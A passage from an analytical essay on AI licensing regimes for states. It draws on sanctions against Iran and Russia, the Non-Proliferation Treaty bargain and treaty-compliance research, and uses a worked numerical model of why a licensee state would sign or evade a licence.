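Sanctions on Iran worked best when many governments joined in. The United States and the European Union jointly restricted its oil trade from 2012, and its crude exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day in 2011 to about 1.1 million in 2013. Iran's president acknowledged in 2013 that the damage was severe and that the country needed a quick settlement. The 2015 nuclear agreement followed, although sabotage and cyberattacks on the nuclear programme had added to the pressure. The United States left the agreement in 2018 and restored its sanctions without European support. Exports fell below half a million barrels a day, but by 2024 they had recovered to around 1.5 million, with most of the oil going to China.

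The 2015 agreement with Iran lifted UN sanctions but included a way to restore them that no permanent member of the Security Council could block, which diplomats called "snapback". Any party that thought Iran was seriously in breach could notify the Council. The old sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them off, and any permanent member could guarantee their return by vetoing that vote.

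France, Germany and Britain started the 30-day process for restoring UN sanctions on Iran in August 2025. Russia and China proposed a six-month delay, but only four of the Security Council's 15 members supported it, according to Reuters' *Russian and Chinese push to delay return of Iran sanctions fails* (2025). The sanctions came back on the evening of 27 September, New York time. They freeze Iranian assets abroad, ban arms deals and penalise work on ballistic missiles.

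Russia's envoy denied that any snapback had taken place, according to RFE/RL (2025). An American analyst quoted in the same report suggested judging the result by whether the United States and Europe could recreate a panel of experts to investigate violations. They could not do so, as the UN secretary-general proposed members but they were never approved. On 17 September 2026 Russia and China vetoed an American proposal to extend the panel's mandate, which had eleven votes in favour and two against (AP, *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring*, 2026). A week earlier both had again rejected the legitimacy of the sanctions committee, which effectively blocked its work, according to Kossaify's *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* (2026). Under snapback, Russia and China could not veto the decision to sanction Iran,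 but they could still veto measures to enforce it. France has said it will study other ways to enforce the sanctions, and one possibility is a monitoring team outside the UN, like the one some governments set up for North Korea.

Most of the pressure on Iran in 2026 came from the United States, which attacked the country in February and began a naval blockade of its ports in April. In June the two governments signed a memorandum to end the war, and Washington suspended its sanctions for a planned 60 days. Before the sanctions returned, Iran exported more than 80 million barrels of oil and fuel, worth over $6 billion, between 18 June and 13 July, according to tanker data in The Yeshiva World's *Iran Earned More Than $6 Billion In Oil Sales*.

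In August the US Treasury began a new campaign against Iran that also threatened its trading partners. It did not say which countries it meant or when it would act. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent admitted that imposing secondary sanctions at once could "blow up the global financial system" (Ben Ari, 2026, *Trump’s Iran ‘economic D-Day’ lands as another threat*). *Iran oil exports vanish as regional flows surpass prewar levels* (Khatinoglu, 2026) reports that Iran's new oil exports had almost stopped by the start of October. *US Treasury says its moves to isolate Iran's economy are working* (Shalal, 2026) reports that the US has sanctioned 1,700 targets since February 2025 and that Iran's currency has hit a record low.

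The Treasury's evidence is about economic damage, not compliance with the demand over nuclear weapons. Inspectors still cannot enter the bombed nuclear sites. Even if Iran gave way, the sanctions would not count as a success under Pape's test, because a war and a blockade would explain the change at least as well.

### Russian missiles with American chips

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the European Union, Japan and others banned exports of many electronic goods to Russia. These controls were meant to keep parts from Russia's weapons makers, so Pape would not call them sanctions, but they are the closest large precedent for cutting a state off from chips. Russia depended heavily on foreign parts. RUSI found at least 450 different foreign components in 27 Russian weapons and military systems, most of them from American companies.

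Russia's imports of the goods its weapons makers needed most fell sharply in spring 2022, then recovered as traders in China, Hong Kong, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates bought the goods and resold them to Russia. The Kyiv School of Economics estimated that Russia imported about $8.8 billion of these goods in the first ten months of 2023, only 10 per cent less than before the invasion. The Japanese newspaper Nikkei found at least $740 million of American chips in Russian customs records for 2022, and three-quarters of those shipments had come from Hong Kong or mainland China.

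Evasion was expensive, though. The Bank of Finland's research institute for emerging economies calculated that prices of controlled goods from China rose 87 per cent for Russian buyers between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9 per cent for buyers elsewhere. Threatening banks worked better than trying to stop shipments. In December 2023 the United States said it would punish foreign banks that handled payments for Russia's arms industry. Many Turkish and Chinese banks started refusing Russian business, and Turkey's exports to Russia fell by about a third in the first quarter of 2024.

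Yalcin and colleagues found that sanctions had reduced Russia's overall goods trade with the countries imposing them, but by relatively little on average. The journal version, *The Global Sanctions Data Base—Release 4* (Yalcin, Felbermayr and colleagues), adds that falling trade costs may offset this effect and could even leave Russia better off.

### Which licensees would be exposed

State A would be a promising target for sanctions. It is on good terms with its supplier, its banks need dollars, and it has no permanent seat on the Security Council. In Hufbauer's figures, friendly states give way more than twice as often as hostile ones. Civil use of the technology might make State A even more vulnerable. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, argues that countries with nuclear power stations are more exposed to nonproliferation sanctions than countries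 without them, and a government whose tax office depends on a foreign AI model would have a similar weakness.

Allies don't always comply with sanctions. In December 2020 the United States imposed sanctions on Turkey's arms procurement agency for buying the Russian S-400, and Turkey kept the system. Success also depends on the demand. Sanctions against military adventures have fared worst, and by Hufbauer's count none has succeeded since 1970. That record would apply if a licensor imposed sanctions because State A's army was using a model to fight a war.

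Miller's finding about programmes that are already running also affects when penalties need to be set. A nuclear weapons programme takes years, which gives a government time to think about sanctions before it has invested much. But State A's army could move its targeting software into the national data centre in one evening. The licence would therefore have to state the penalties when State A signed it, because a threat made after the move was discovered would probably be too late to deter anything.

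### How quickly evasion would work

Russia took about a year to rebuild most of its supply, and it has to keep buying because its missiles use up the parts. State A would need to obtain its chips only once. A thousand H100 chips could complete a forbidden training run in a month. They would fill 125 servers, which together weigh about 16 tonnes and would fit on one or two lorries. State A might not need to import anything if it could rent computing power abroad through a front company.

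The licensor would have an advantage that the coalition against Russia lacked. Dozens of companies make the ordinary chips found in missiles, and thousands of distributors sell them, but advanced AI chips come from so few suppliers that records of who bought them could be far better. However, smugglers have already moved AI servers worth hundreds of millions of dollars through third countries, and an 87 per cent mark-up would not deter a defence ministry that wanted a few thousand chips.

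Sanctions can fail because a single country helps the target. Early, another contributor to Cato Unbound, examined nearly a hundred cases of American sanctions between 1950 and 2002 and found that even one country sharply increasing its trade with the target made the sanctions 30 per cent less likely to succeed in that year. For decades the United Arab Emirates helped Iran in this way, and Canada, Japan and several European countries helped Cuba. America's closest military allies were much more likely than other countries to do this.

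### Allies' companies

Secondary sanctions are the obvious way to stop foreign companies from trading with a sanctioned state, but they would fall on companies in friendly countries. Suppose a French company runs part of State A's data centre. Washington could order it to leave or lose its American customers, dollar accounts and chip supply. The company would probably leave, but the French government would have a new reason to want chips and banking services that Washington can't cut off.

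In 1982 the United States ordered European companies that used American technology to stop supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. Allied European governments told the companies to honour their contracts, and President Reagan dropped the order within months. Hufbauer advises against cancelling existing contracts except in extreme situations. An AI licensor could follow this advice by banning new business but letting foreign operators finish the work they have already agreed to do, though State A's army would benefit from the delay.

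A small group of suppliers might need fewer threats. Early and a co-author found that the Arab League and the European Union kept their members from undercutting sanctions much better than large bodies such as the UN, which have too many members to monitor. The governments that control the AI chip supply chain are few enough to form such a group, though China could still supply State A from outside it.

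### Punishing a breach or pressing for something else

A penalty gives State A a reason to comply only if compliance ends the penalty. American sanctions on Iran have accumulated over more than four decades and concern its missiles, support for armed groups and human rights record as well as its nuclear work. When Washington offered relief in June 2026, *Undoing the 'tangled nest' of Iran sanctions won't be easy or quick* (Shalal and Gardner, 2026) reported that undoing the restrictions could take years, partly because private companies stay wary after the law changes. Miller (2019) recommends prompt, meaningful relief that does not depend on the target changing its behaviour on many unrelated issues.

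A licensor could list in State A's licence the breaches that trigger sanctions, the limit on each penalty, and what State A must do to end it, such as removing the army's software and letting inspectors confirm the removal. The licence could also include a snapback clause, under which a penalty takes effect unless the licensors vote to stop it. These terms would prevent a supplier from later using the sanctions to seek unrelated concessions, such as lower tariffs or a vote at the UN.

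Supplier governments would find this hard to accept, because they would be tempted to use a threat that works for one purpose for others too. The American draft rule on chips in early 2026 already mixed security conditions with demands for investment. Sanctions relief can also depend on people who never signed the licence. Congress has written many of the American sanctions on Iran into law, so a president can waive them for a time but not repeal them. State A would do better to insist on penalties that the licensor's government can lift on its own authority, such as a freeze on export licences.

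## Why would a state accept a licence, and why would it evade one?

A licence's penalties can only work on a state that has signed it, and State A is free to refuse. Most governments have already faced a comparable choice. Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), nearly all of them have agreed to give up nuclear weapons and admit inspectors.

### The nuclear bargain

In return for inspection, Article IV of the NPT recognises every member's right to peaceful nuclear energy, and members able to help others develop it promise to do so. According to the Carnegie Endowment, this had to be a bargain because nobody could force the nuclear powers to disarm or the other states to give up their right to build a bomb. The rules therefore had to serve the core interests of the states giving something up. One of those interests was restraint by rivals, because a government could more safely do without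 the bomb if its neighbours did too.

*Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime* (Verdier 2008) treats the NPT as a contract that the nuclear powers offered to all other states. In Verdier's model, two rival states each decide whether to join. A state gains *z* if it alone has the bomb and loses *z* if only its rival does. Building a bomb costs *c*. The nuclear powers offer a reward *a* for joining and threaten a penalty *d* for staying out.

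If the rival stays out, joining is worth −z + a and staying out is worth −c − d. If the rival joins, joining is worth a and staying out is worth z − c − d. Both comparisons reduce to the same condition, under which a state joins if

a + d ≥ z − c

The nuclear powers could therefore win over a reluctant state with a larger reward, a harsher penalty for refusing, or both. An offer generous enough for the most reluctant state would have given all the others more than they needed to join, so the nuclear powers offered a standard treaty and added private deals where necessary.

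The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's own terms were enough to persuade countries such as Mexico, Peru, Senegal and Morocco to sign. They were at peace with their neighbours, and signing gave them American fuel for research reactors. Verdier thinks some of them would have accepted much less in return. Sweden had more to give up, since it could have built a bomb quickly. Its prime minister told the United States in 1963 that Sweden did not want a bomb, but that its decision would depend on whether West Germany got one.

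Other governments wanted protection. Norway gave up the option of building nuclear weapons once it was in NATO. The United States persuaded South Korea to abandon a plant for separating plutonium by threatening to stop supplies for a reactor under construction and promising to keep American troops in the country. Israel, India and Pakistan, which had dangerous rivals, never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

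The promise of peaceful technology therefore seems to have attracted mainly the states that were giving up least. On AI, the United States has also ended up making private deals of the kind Verdier describes, though by a different route. It dropped its standard framework of 2025 before enforcing it, then negotiated with Gulf governments one at a time.

Verdier assumes that the nuclear powers would keep their promises, but he also notes that Soviet security guarantees lost credibility in the late 1980s and that Russia withdrew them in 1991. He links this to faster weapons programmes in North Korea, Iraq and Iran. The link is most convincing for North Korea, because Iraq's programme was already well under way.

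### Who restrains the rivals?

State A would also want to know that its neighbours' armies faced the same limits. Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, argue that the NPT could provide this assurance only because the United States and the Soviet Union worked together to coerce states that refused to join or broke the rules. The superpowers could manage this because most states complied voluntarily, and they did so partly because they expected the superpowers to stop their rivals from getting nuclear weapons.

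In *Article Review Forum 68*, introduced by Maddux (2017), the historian Leopoldo Nuti thought that Coe and Vaynman had paid too little attention to the wider Cold War, including Soviet fear of a nuclear-armed West Germany. Another reviewer, Hal Brands, recalled that the United States put aside its objections to Pakistan's nuclear programme when other interests mattered more. A licensor of AI would be tempted to do the same with any neighbour of State A that it needed as an ally.

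The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* warns that rivalry among the United States, China and Russia is eroding the cooperation that supported the nuclear rules. An AI licence would have to begin without that cooperation.

### Peaceful help and later bombs

Civil nuclear assistance, the reward for joining the NPT, may also have helped some states build weapons. Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) studied more than 2,000 civil nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000 and found that countries that received peaceful help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to succeed, especially if they also faced security threats. Even training scientists or supplying a research reactor raised the likelihood. Iran, for example, secretly separated plutonium between 1988 and 1992 from fuel pellets irradiated in its Tehran research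 reactor, according to a guest post published by the Council on Foreign Relations.

The main difficulty is knowing whether the civil help or the wish for a bomb came first. A government that already wants a bomb has a good reason to ask for civil help, so some of the link between the two may reflect its intentions rather than the effect of the help. *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010) contains replies to the finding from four other researchers. Miller's later argument about nuclear energy points the other way, but both effects can be real, since supplies from abroad make a weapons programme easier and also give the supplier a hold over the buyer.

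The risk Fuhrmann identified is greater for AI, because State A's army could switch a civil data centre to military work overnight. To attract State A, the licensor would offer the same machines that State A would need to cheat.

### Do states keep the promises they make?

In the early 1990s the American law scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that states mostly comply with their treaties and that punishment has little to do with it. They attributed most breaches to vague wording, governments that lack the means to comply, or social and economic changes that nobody controls. They recommended settling disputes through discussion, giving technical and financial help, and making each state's conduct more visible to the others. They regarded sanctions as costly and politically suspect, partly because only powerful states can impose them.

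Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that compliance with treaties was high but argued that this was because states mostly sign treaties that require little change. They compared these states to a school orchestra that rehearses less but still makes few mistakes because it has switched to easier music. The SALT II arms agreement, for instance, let the number of nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70 per cent, close to what both superpowers had already planned. Most of the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals under the Montreal Protocol came before governments had ratified it.

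They also showed why stricter treaties need stronger enforcement. In their example, two countries start with 100 per cent tariffs, and each can punish cheating by raising its tariffs again for a time. As the agreed cut gets larger, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from cooperating. Two periods of punishment are enough to sustain a 5 per cent cut, but even permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut larger than about 37 per cent.

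The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s demanded more than most arms agreements, and its members broke it often. Two American aircraft carriers displaced nearly 36,000 tons, against a limit of 33,000, and a Japanese and an Italian cruiser each exceeded its announced size by a fifth. Confusion about the rules cannot explain most of these violations.

Some deep agreements have worked with little enforcement. Treaties at the end of the Cold War eliminated a whole class of missiles and cut the strategic warheads they covered by about 40 per cent. Downs and colleagues suggest that these cuts look deeper than they were because the Soviet system was collapsing. That explanation fits the missile treaty less well, because the superpowers signed it in 1987, four years before the Soviet Union ended.

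On balance, their argument is the more useful guide for a licensor, although the Chayeses were probably right about many smaller breaches. A health ministry that forgets to log a repair, for example, needs help with its records. But a high rate of compliance with easy terms, such as not reselling chips, would be weak evidence that State A's army would stay out of the data centre in a war.

### State A's choice in invented numbers

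A simple calculation shows how the reasons to sign and the reasons to cheat are connected. The units are invented and only their relative size matters. Suppose that licensed AI is worth *V* = 100 to State A. Inspection costs it *M* = 15, including the secrets it exposes. There is a chance *r* that the licensor will cut it off for reasons unrelated to its conduct, which would cost it *S* = 80. *O* is the outside option, or what State A could get without the licence. It accepts if

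V − M − rS > O

If the outside option is poor (*O* = 60), State A accepts when 85 − 80*r* is more than 60, which requires *r* to be below about 31 per cent. If the outside option is good (*O* = 80), *r* has to be below about 6 per cent.

If the licensor catches State A cheating after it signs, State A loses the licence and falls back on its outside option, a loss of *L* = V − M − O. If the chance of being caught is *p*, State A complies when the gain from cheating is at most the expected loss, *pL*. For example, if cheating is worth 6 and *p* is 0.3, State A complies when *L* is at least 20.

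| | Poor outside option (O = 60) | Good outside option (O = 80) |
|---|---|---|
| Highest risk of arbitrary cut-off that State A would accept | about 31% | about 6% |
| Loss if caught (L) | 25 | 5 |
| Expected loss from cheating (pL) | 7.5 | 1.5 |
| Gain from cheating | 6 | 6 |
| State A's choice | Complies | Cheats |

Better inspection would not deter State A in the second case, because the state would gain 6 and lose only 5 even if it were certain to be caught. The licensor would need a further penalty worth at least 15, such as trade sanctions, to bring the expected loss up to 6.

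The formula for *L* assumes that an honest State A would keep its licence. If the licensor might end it anyway, State A has less to lose by cheating. Subtracting *rS* from *L* in the first case gives 0.3 × (25 − 80r), which falls below 6 once *r* passes about 6 per cent. If the risk is between about 6 and 31 per cent, State A would sign the licence and then break it. A licensor that uses cut-offs for other purposes could therefore still find plenty of willing licensees, but they would be more likely to cheat.

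A bad offer can also attract states that intend to cheat while putting off honest ones. With a 10 per cent risk of cut-off and an alternative worth 80, an honest State A would value the licence at 77 and refuse it, but a State A that intended to cheat would value it at up to 83 and sign.

A temporary cut-off would do less damage. The figure of 80 for *S* assumes that State A loses access for good after its ministries have come to rely on it. If the rules restored access within weeks unless reviewers confirmed the reason for the cut-off, *S* might be only 10, and State A could accept a risk of up to 50 per cent even with the good outside option.

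#### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation treats State A as a single decision-maker, but the defence ministry might gain from cheating while hospitals bear the loss. It also leaves out rivals. If the licence bound a hostile neighbour too, and that was worth another 10 to State A, the highest acceptable risk with a good outside option would rise from about 6 to about 19 per cent.

The numbers would also change over time. A gain from cheating that is worth 6 in peacetime could be worth 40 in a war, more than the whole of *L*. The inspections most likely to catch a misuse also reveal the most about the army, so the chance of detection and the burden of inspection would tend to rise together. The licensor may also catch State A but decide to do nothing, as states that supply arms sometimes have. A government has to guess at all these values, so two governments with the same facts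 could reach opposite decisions.

### What State A could get elsewhere

A state without a licence can still get a good open-weight model in late 2026. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long ago a publicly available closed model first matched the best open model's score. On 3 December the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the leading American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's gap was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it grows each day until a better open model appears.

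Other measurements give longer delays. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the average delay at four months in May 2026, and at six to seven months for cybersecurity in October. The British AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a similar gap of four to seven months, compared with six to ten through most of 2025. *How far behind are open models?* found a delay of roughly four to six months on tests with public questions but eight to ten on private ones. Open models may therefore be weaker on unfamiliar work than their public scores suggest.

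A delay of even ten months would hardly affect State A's tax authority. It would affect the cyber security centre more, because attackers with newer models could find flaws that the centre had missed.

Price is not much of an obstacle to evading a licence. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Moonshot charges half as much for hosted use of the model as Anthropic does for Claude Opus 5.5, and that the two models scored 55 and 58 on one independent index. If State A rented Kimi, it would depend on a Chinese company instead of an American one, but if it downloaded the weights, nobody could take the model away.

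A state that gets its model elsewhere would still need chips to run it, and its alternatives for those are weaker. The Institute for Progress (IFP) judges that China lags far behind the United States in deploying chips on a large scale, though it might win over smaller customers by bundling a modest number of chips with other infrastructure. A licensor therefore has more leverage through chips than through models. State A, which has requested 100,000 chips, probably has weaker alternatives to a licence than a ministry that wanted only a capable model.

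A national AI programme would only slowly improve State A's alternatives to accepting a licence, because most such programmes rely on foreign partners. It would reduce State A's dependence on any one company's model sooner than its dependence on imported chips.

The June 2026 cut-off led governments that had treated the risk of arbitrary withdrawal as theoretical to take it seriously, though nobody can estimate that risk from one event. Rieger quotes Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, who called the order a "massive wake-up call". Cohere sells an alternative to American models, so Gomez had a commercial reason to say this, but Canada's prime minister drew much the same lesson.

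### What evasion would look like

The simplest way to evade a licence would be to use a different AI system. State A could use its licensed model for tax returns, as promised, while its army planned strikes with an open model on other machines. Open models can already do dangerous work. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 each. A licence would forbid the army's use of the open model only if it covered all of State A's AI use, and inspectors would then have to search the whole country for the machines.

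Evasion that does break the licence could take several forms:

- The government hides chips or machines from the inspectors, or obtains more through a false buyer.
- A civilian ministry makes requests on behalf of the army.
- Officials copy the model's weights, or use a hosted model's answers to train one of their own.
- A front company rents computing power abroad.
- The government divides a large project into pieces that each stay below a reporting limit.

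Other forms of evasion would be harder to call a breach. State A could interpret "defensive" generously, delay visits on security grounds, or insist that an army doctor's research is civilian. It could also comply until it had received everything it wanted and then withdraw lawfully, which O'Keefe feared could happen under his own proposal. Clear wording and duties that outlast the licence would deal with some of this, but neither would help much against use of the open model.

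### What governments say they want

The United States wants to supply AI to other countries, but it does not want an outside body to write the rules. In April 2026 the Department of Commerce (2026) invited American companies to propose packages for foreign markets that combine chips, data systems, models, security and applications. The department can help finance the chosen packages and give them priority attention in export-control decisions. In November President Trump told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

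IFP supports the export programme and recommends American-operated cloud services for countries that are not close allies, because customers tend to stay with them and the operator can revoke access. It also warns that talk of American "dominance" puts buyers off, and that most countries want the technology without the dependence. It suggests placing the data centres in the buyer's country, protecting data from the operator during processing, and giving governments their own tools for testing models. These measures would make inspection less burdensome for State A, but the operator could still switch the service off.

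Many countries would rather not choose between the United States and China as suppliers. IFP says that Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria have strong reasons to hedge between the two, and it advised giving Brazil, Indonesia and Egypt priority for American support. The American chip rule of November 2026 instead restricted Brazil and Indonesia. The rule pushes both countries towards the cloud services that IFP prefers, but it also gives them a reason to consider buying from China.

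The Gulf states have gone furthest in accepting conditions, and they received a lot in return. IFP notes that the United States spent a year in intensive high-level talks with the United Arab Emirates before the agreements of May 2025. Gulf governments have money and cheap energy, and they want far more chips than China could easily supply, so China is a poor alternative to the United States for what they want most. They have also had to accept few limits on their own use, so by the reasoning of Downs and colleagues, good compliance there would not show that stricter terms would work.

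Britain hopes to arrange a broader agreement. Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, describes the prime minister presenting the country as an honest broker. On 30 November he proposed a "Manchester Compact" for the G20, which Britain will lead in 2027. Its core principle is that humans must always retain control over AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The compact would also cover the disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. Britain's own AI Security Institute sees "significant limitations" in current safety methods, according to the Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

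Nearly every government could agree to the principle, because none intends to lose control of its AI. Independent checks would be harder to accept, and they are the part most likely to be cut back in negotiation. Britain is also less neutral than a broker ideally would be. It hosts no rival to the largest American developers, and in June it asked Washington for an exemption and did not get one.

China objects to the idea that some countries should decide who may use AI, although it controls its own exports. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 declares that all countries have equal rights to develop and use the technology, whatever their size or political system, and opposes technological monopolies and unilateral coercion. In 2025 China proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation. Its position appeals to governments that American rules have placed in a lower category, and helps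 Chinese companies sell to them.

### Would the United States or China accept conditions?

The United States has already refused to let one of its own suppliers, Anthropic, restrict its army's use of AI, so it is very unlikely to accept restrictions from a foreign licensor. The government did set itself one limit in June, when a presidential memorandum banned the use of advanced AI for unauthorised or unlawful surveillance of American citizens (Klare, 2026, *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*). The memorandum was a real instruction to officials, but it mostly repeated existing legal limits, and a president can rewrite it.

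China would have to let foreigners examine data centres that its army might use, and its leaders have at least as much reason to fear what inspectors would learn. Neither country needs anyone else's permission to obtain a leading model, so refusing a licence would leave each almost as well off as accepting one, and sometimes better off.

They might still accept a few limits on each other. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither had wanted to hand that decision to a machine, so the promise required little of them, and it came with no inspections. The nuclear powers similarly promised in the NPT to negotiate towards disarmament, but Verdier notes that the United States and the Soviet Union never kept that promise. The other members complain about this at every review conference, yet nearly all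 of them have stayed in the treaty.

State A might therefore sign a licence that did not bind its licensors, as most states did with the NPT. But the nuclear superpowers also made it harder to refuse. According to Verdier, they had a near-monopoly on nuclear fuel until 1977, and they closed a loophole that had let states outside the treaty buy it on easier terms. If the United States and China agreed on common conditions for chips, and persuaded their companies to stop publishing the strongest models, State A would have much worse alternatives to signing. The two countries now compete for the same customers, so a government that finds one supplier's conditions too strict can ask the other.
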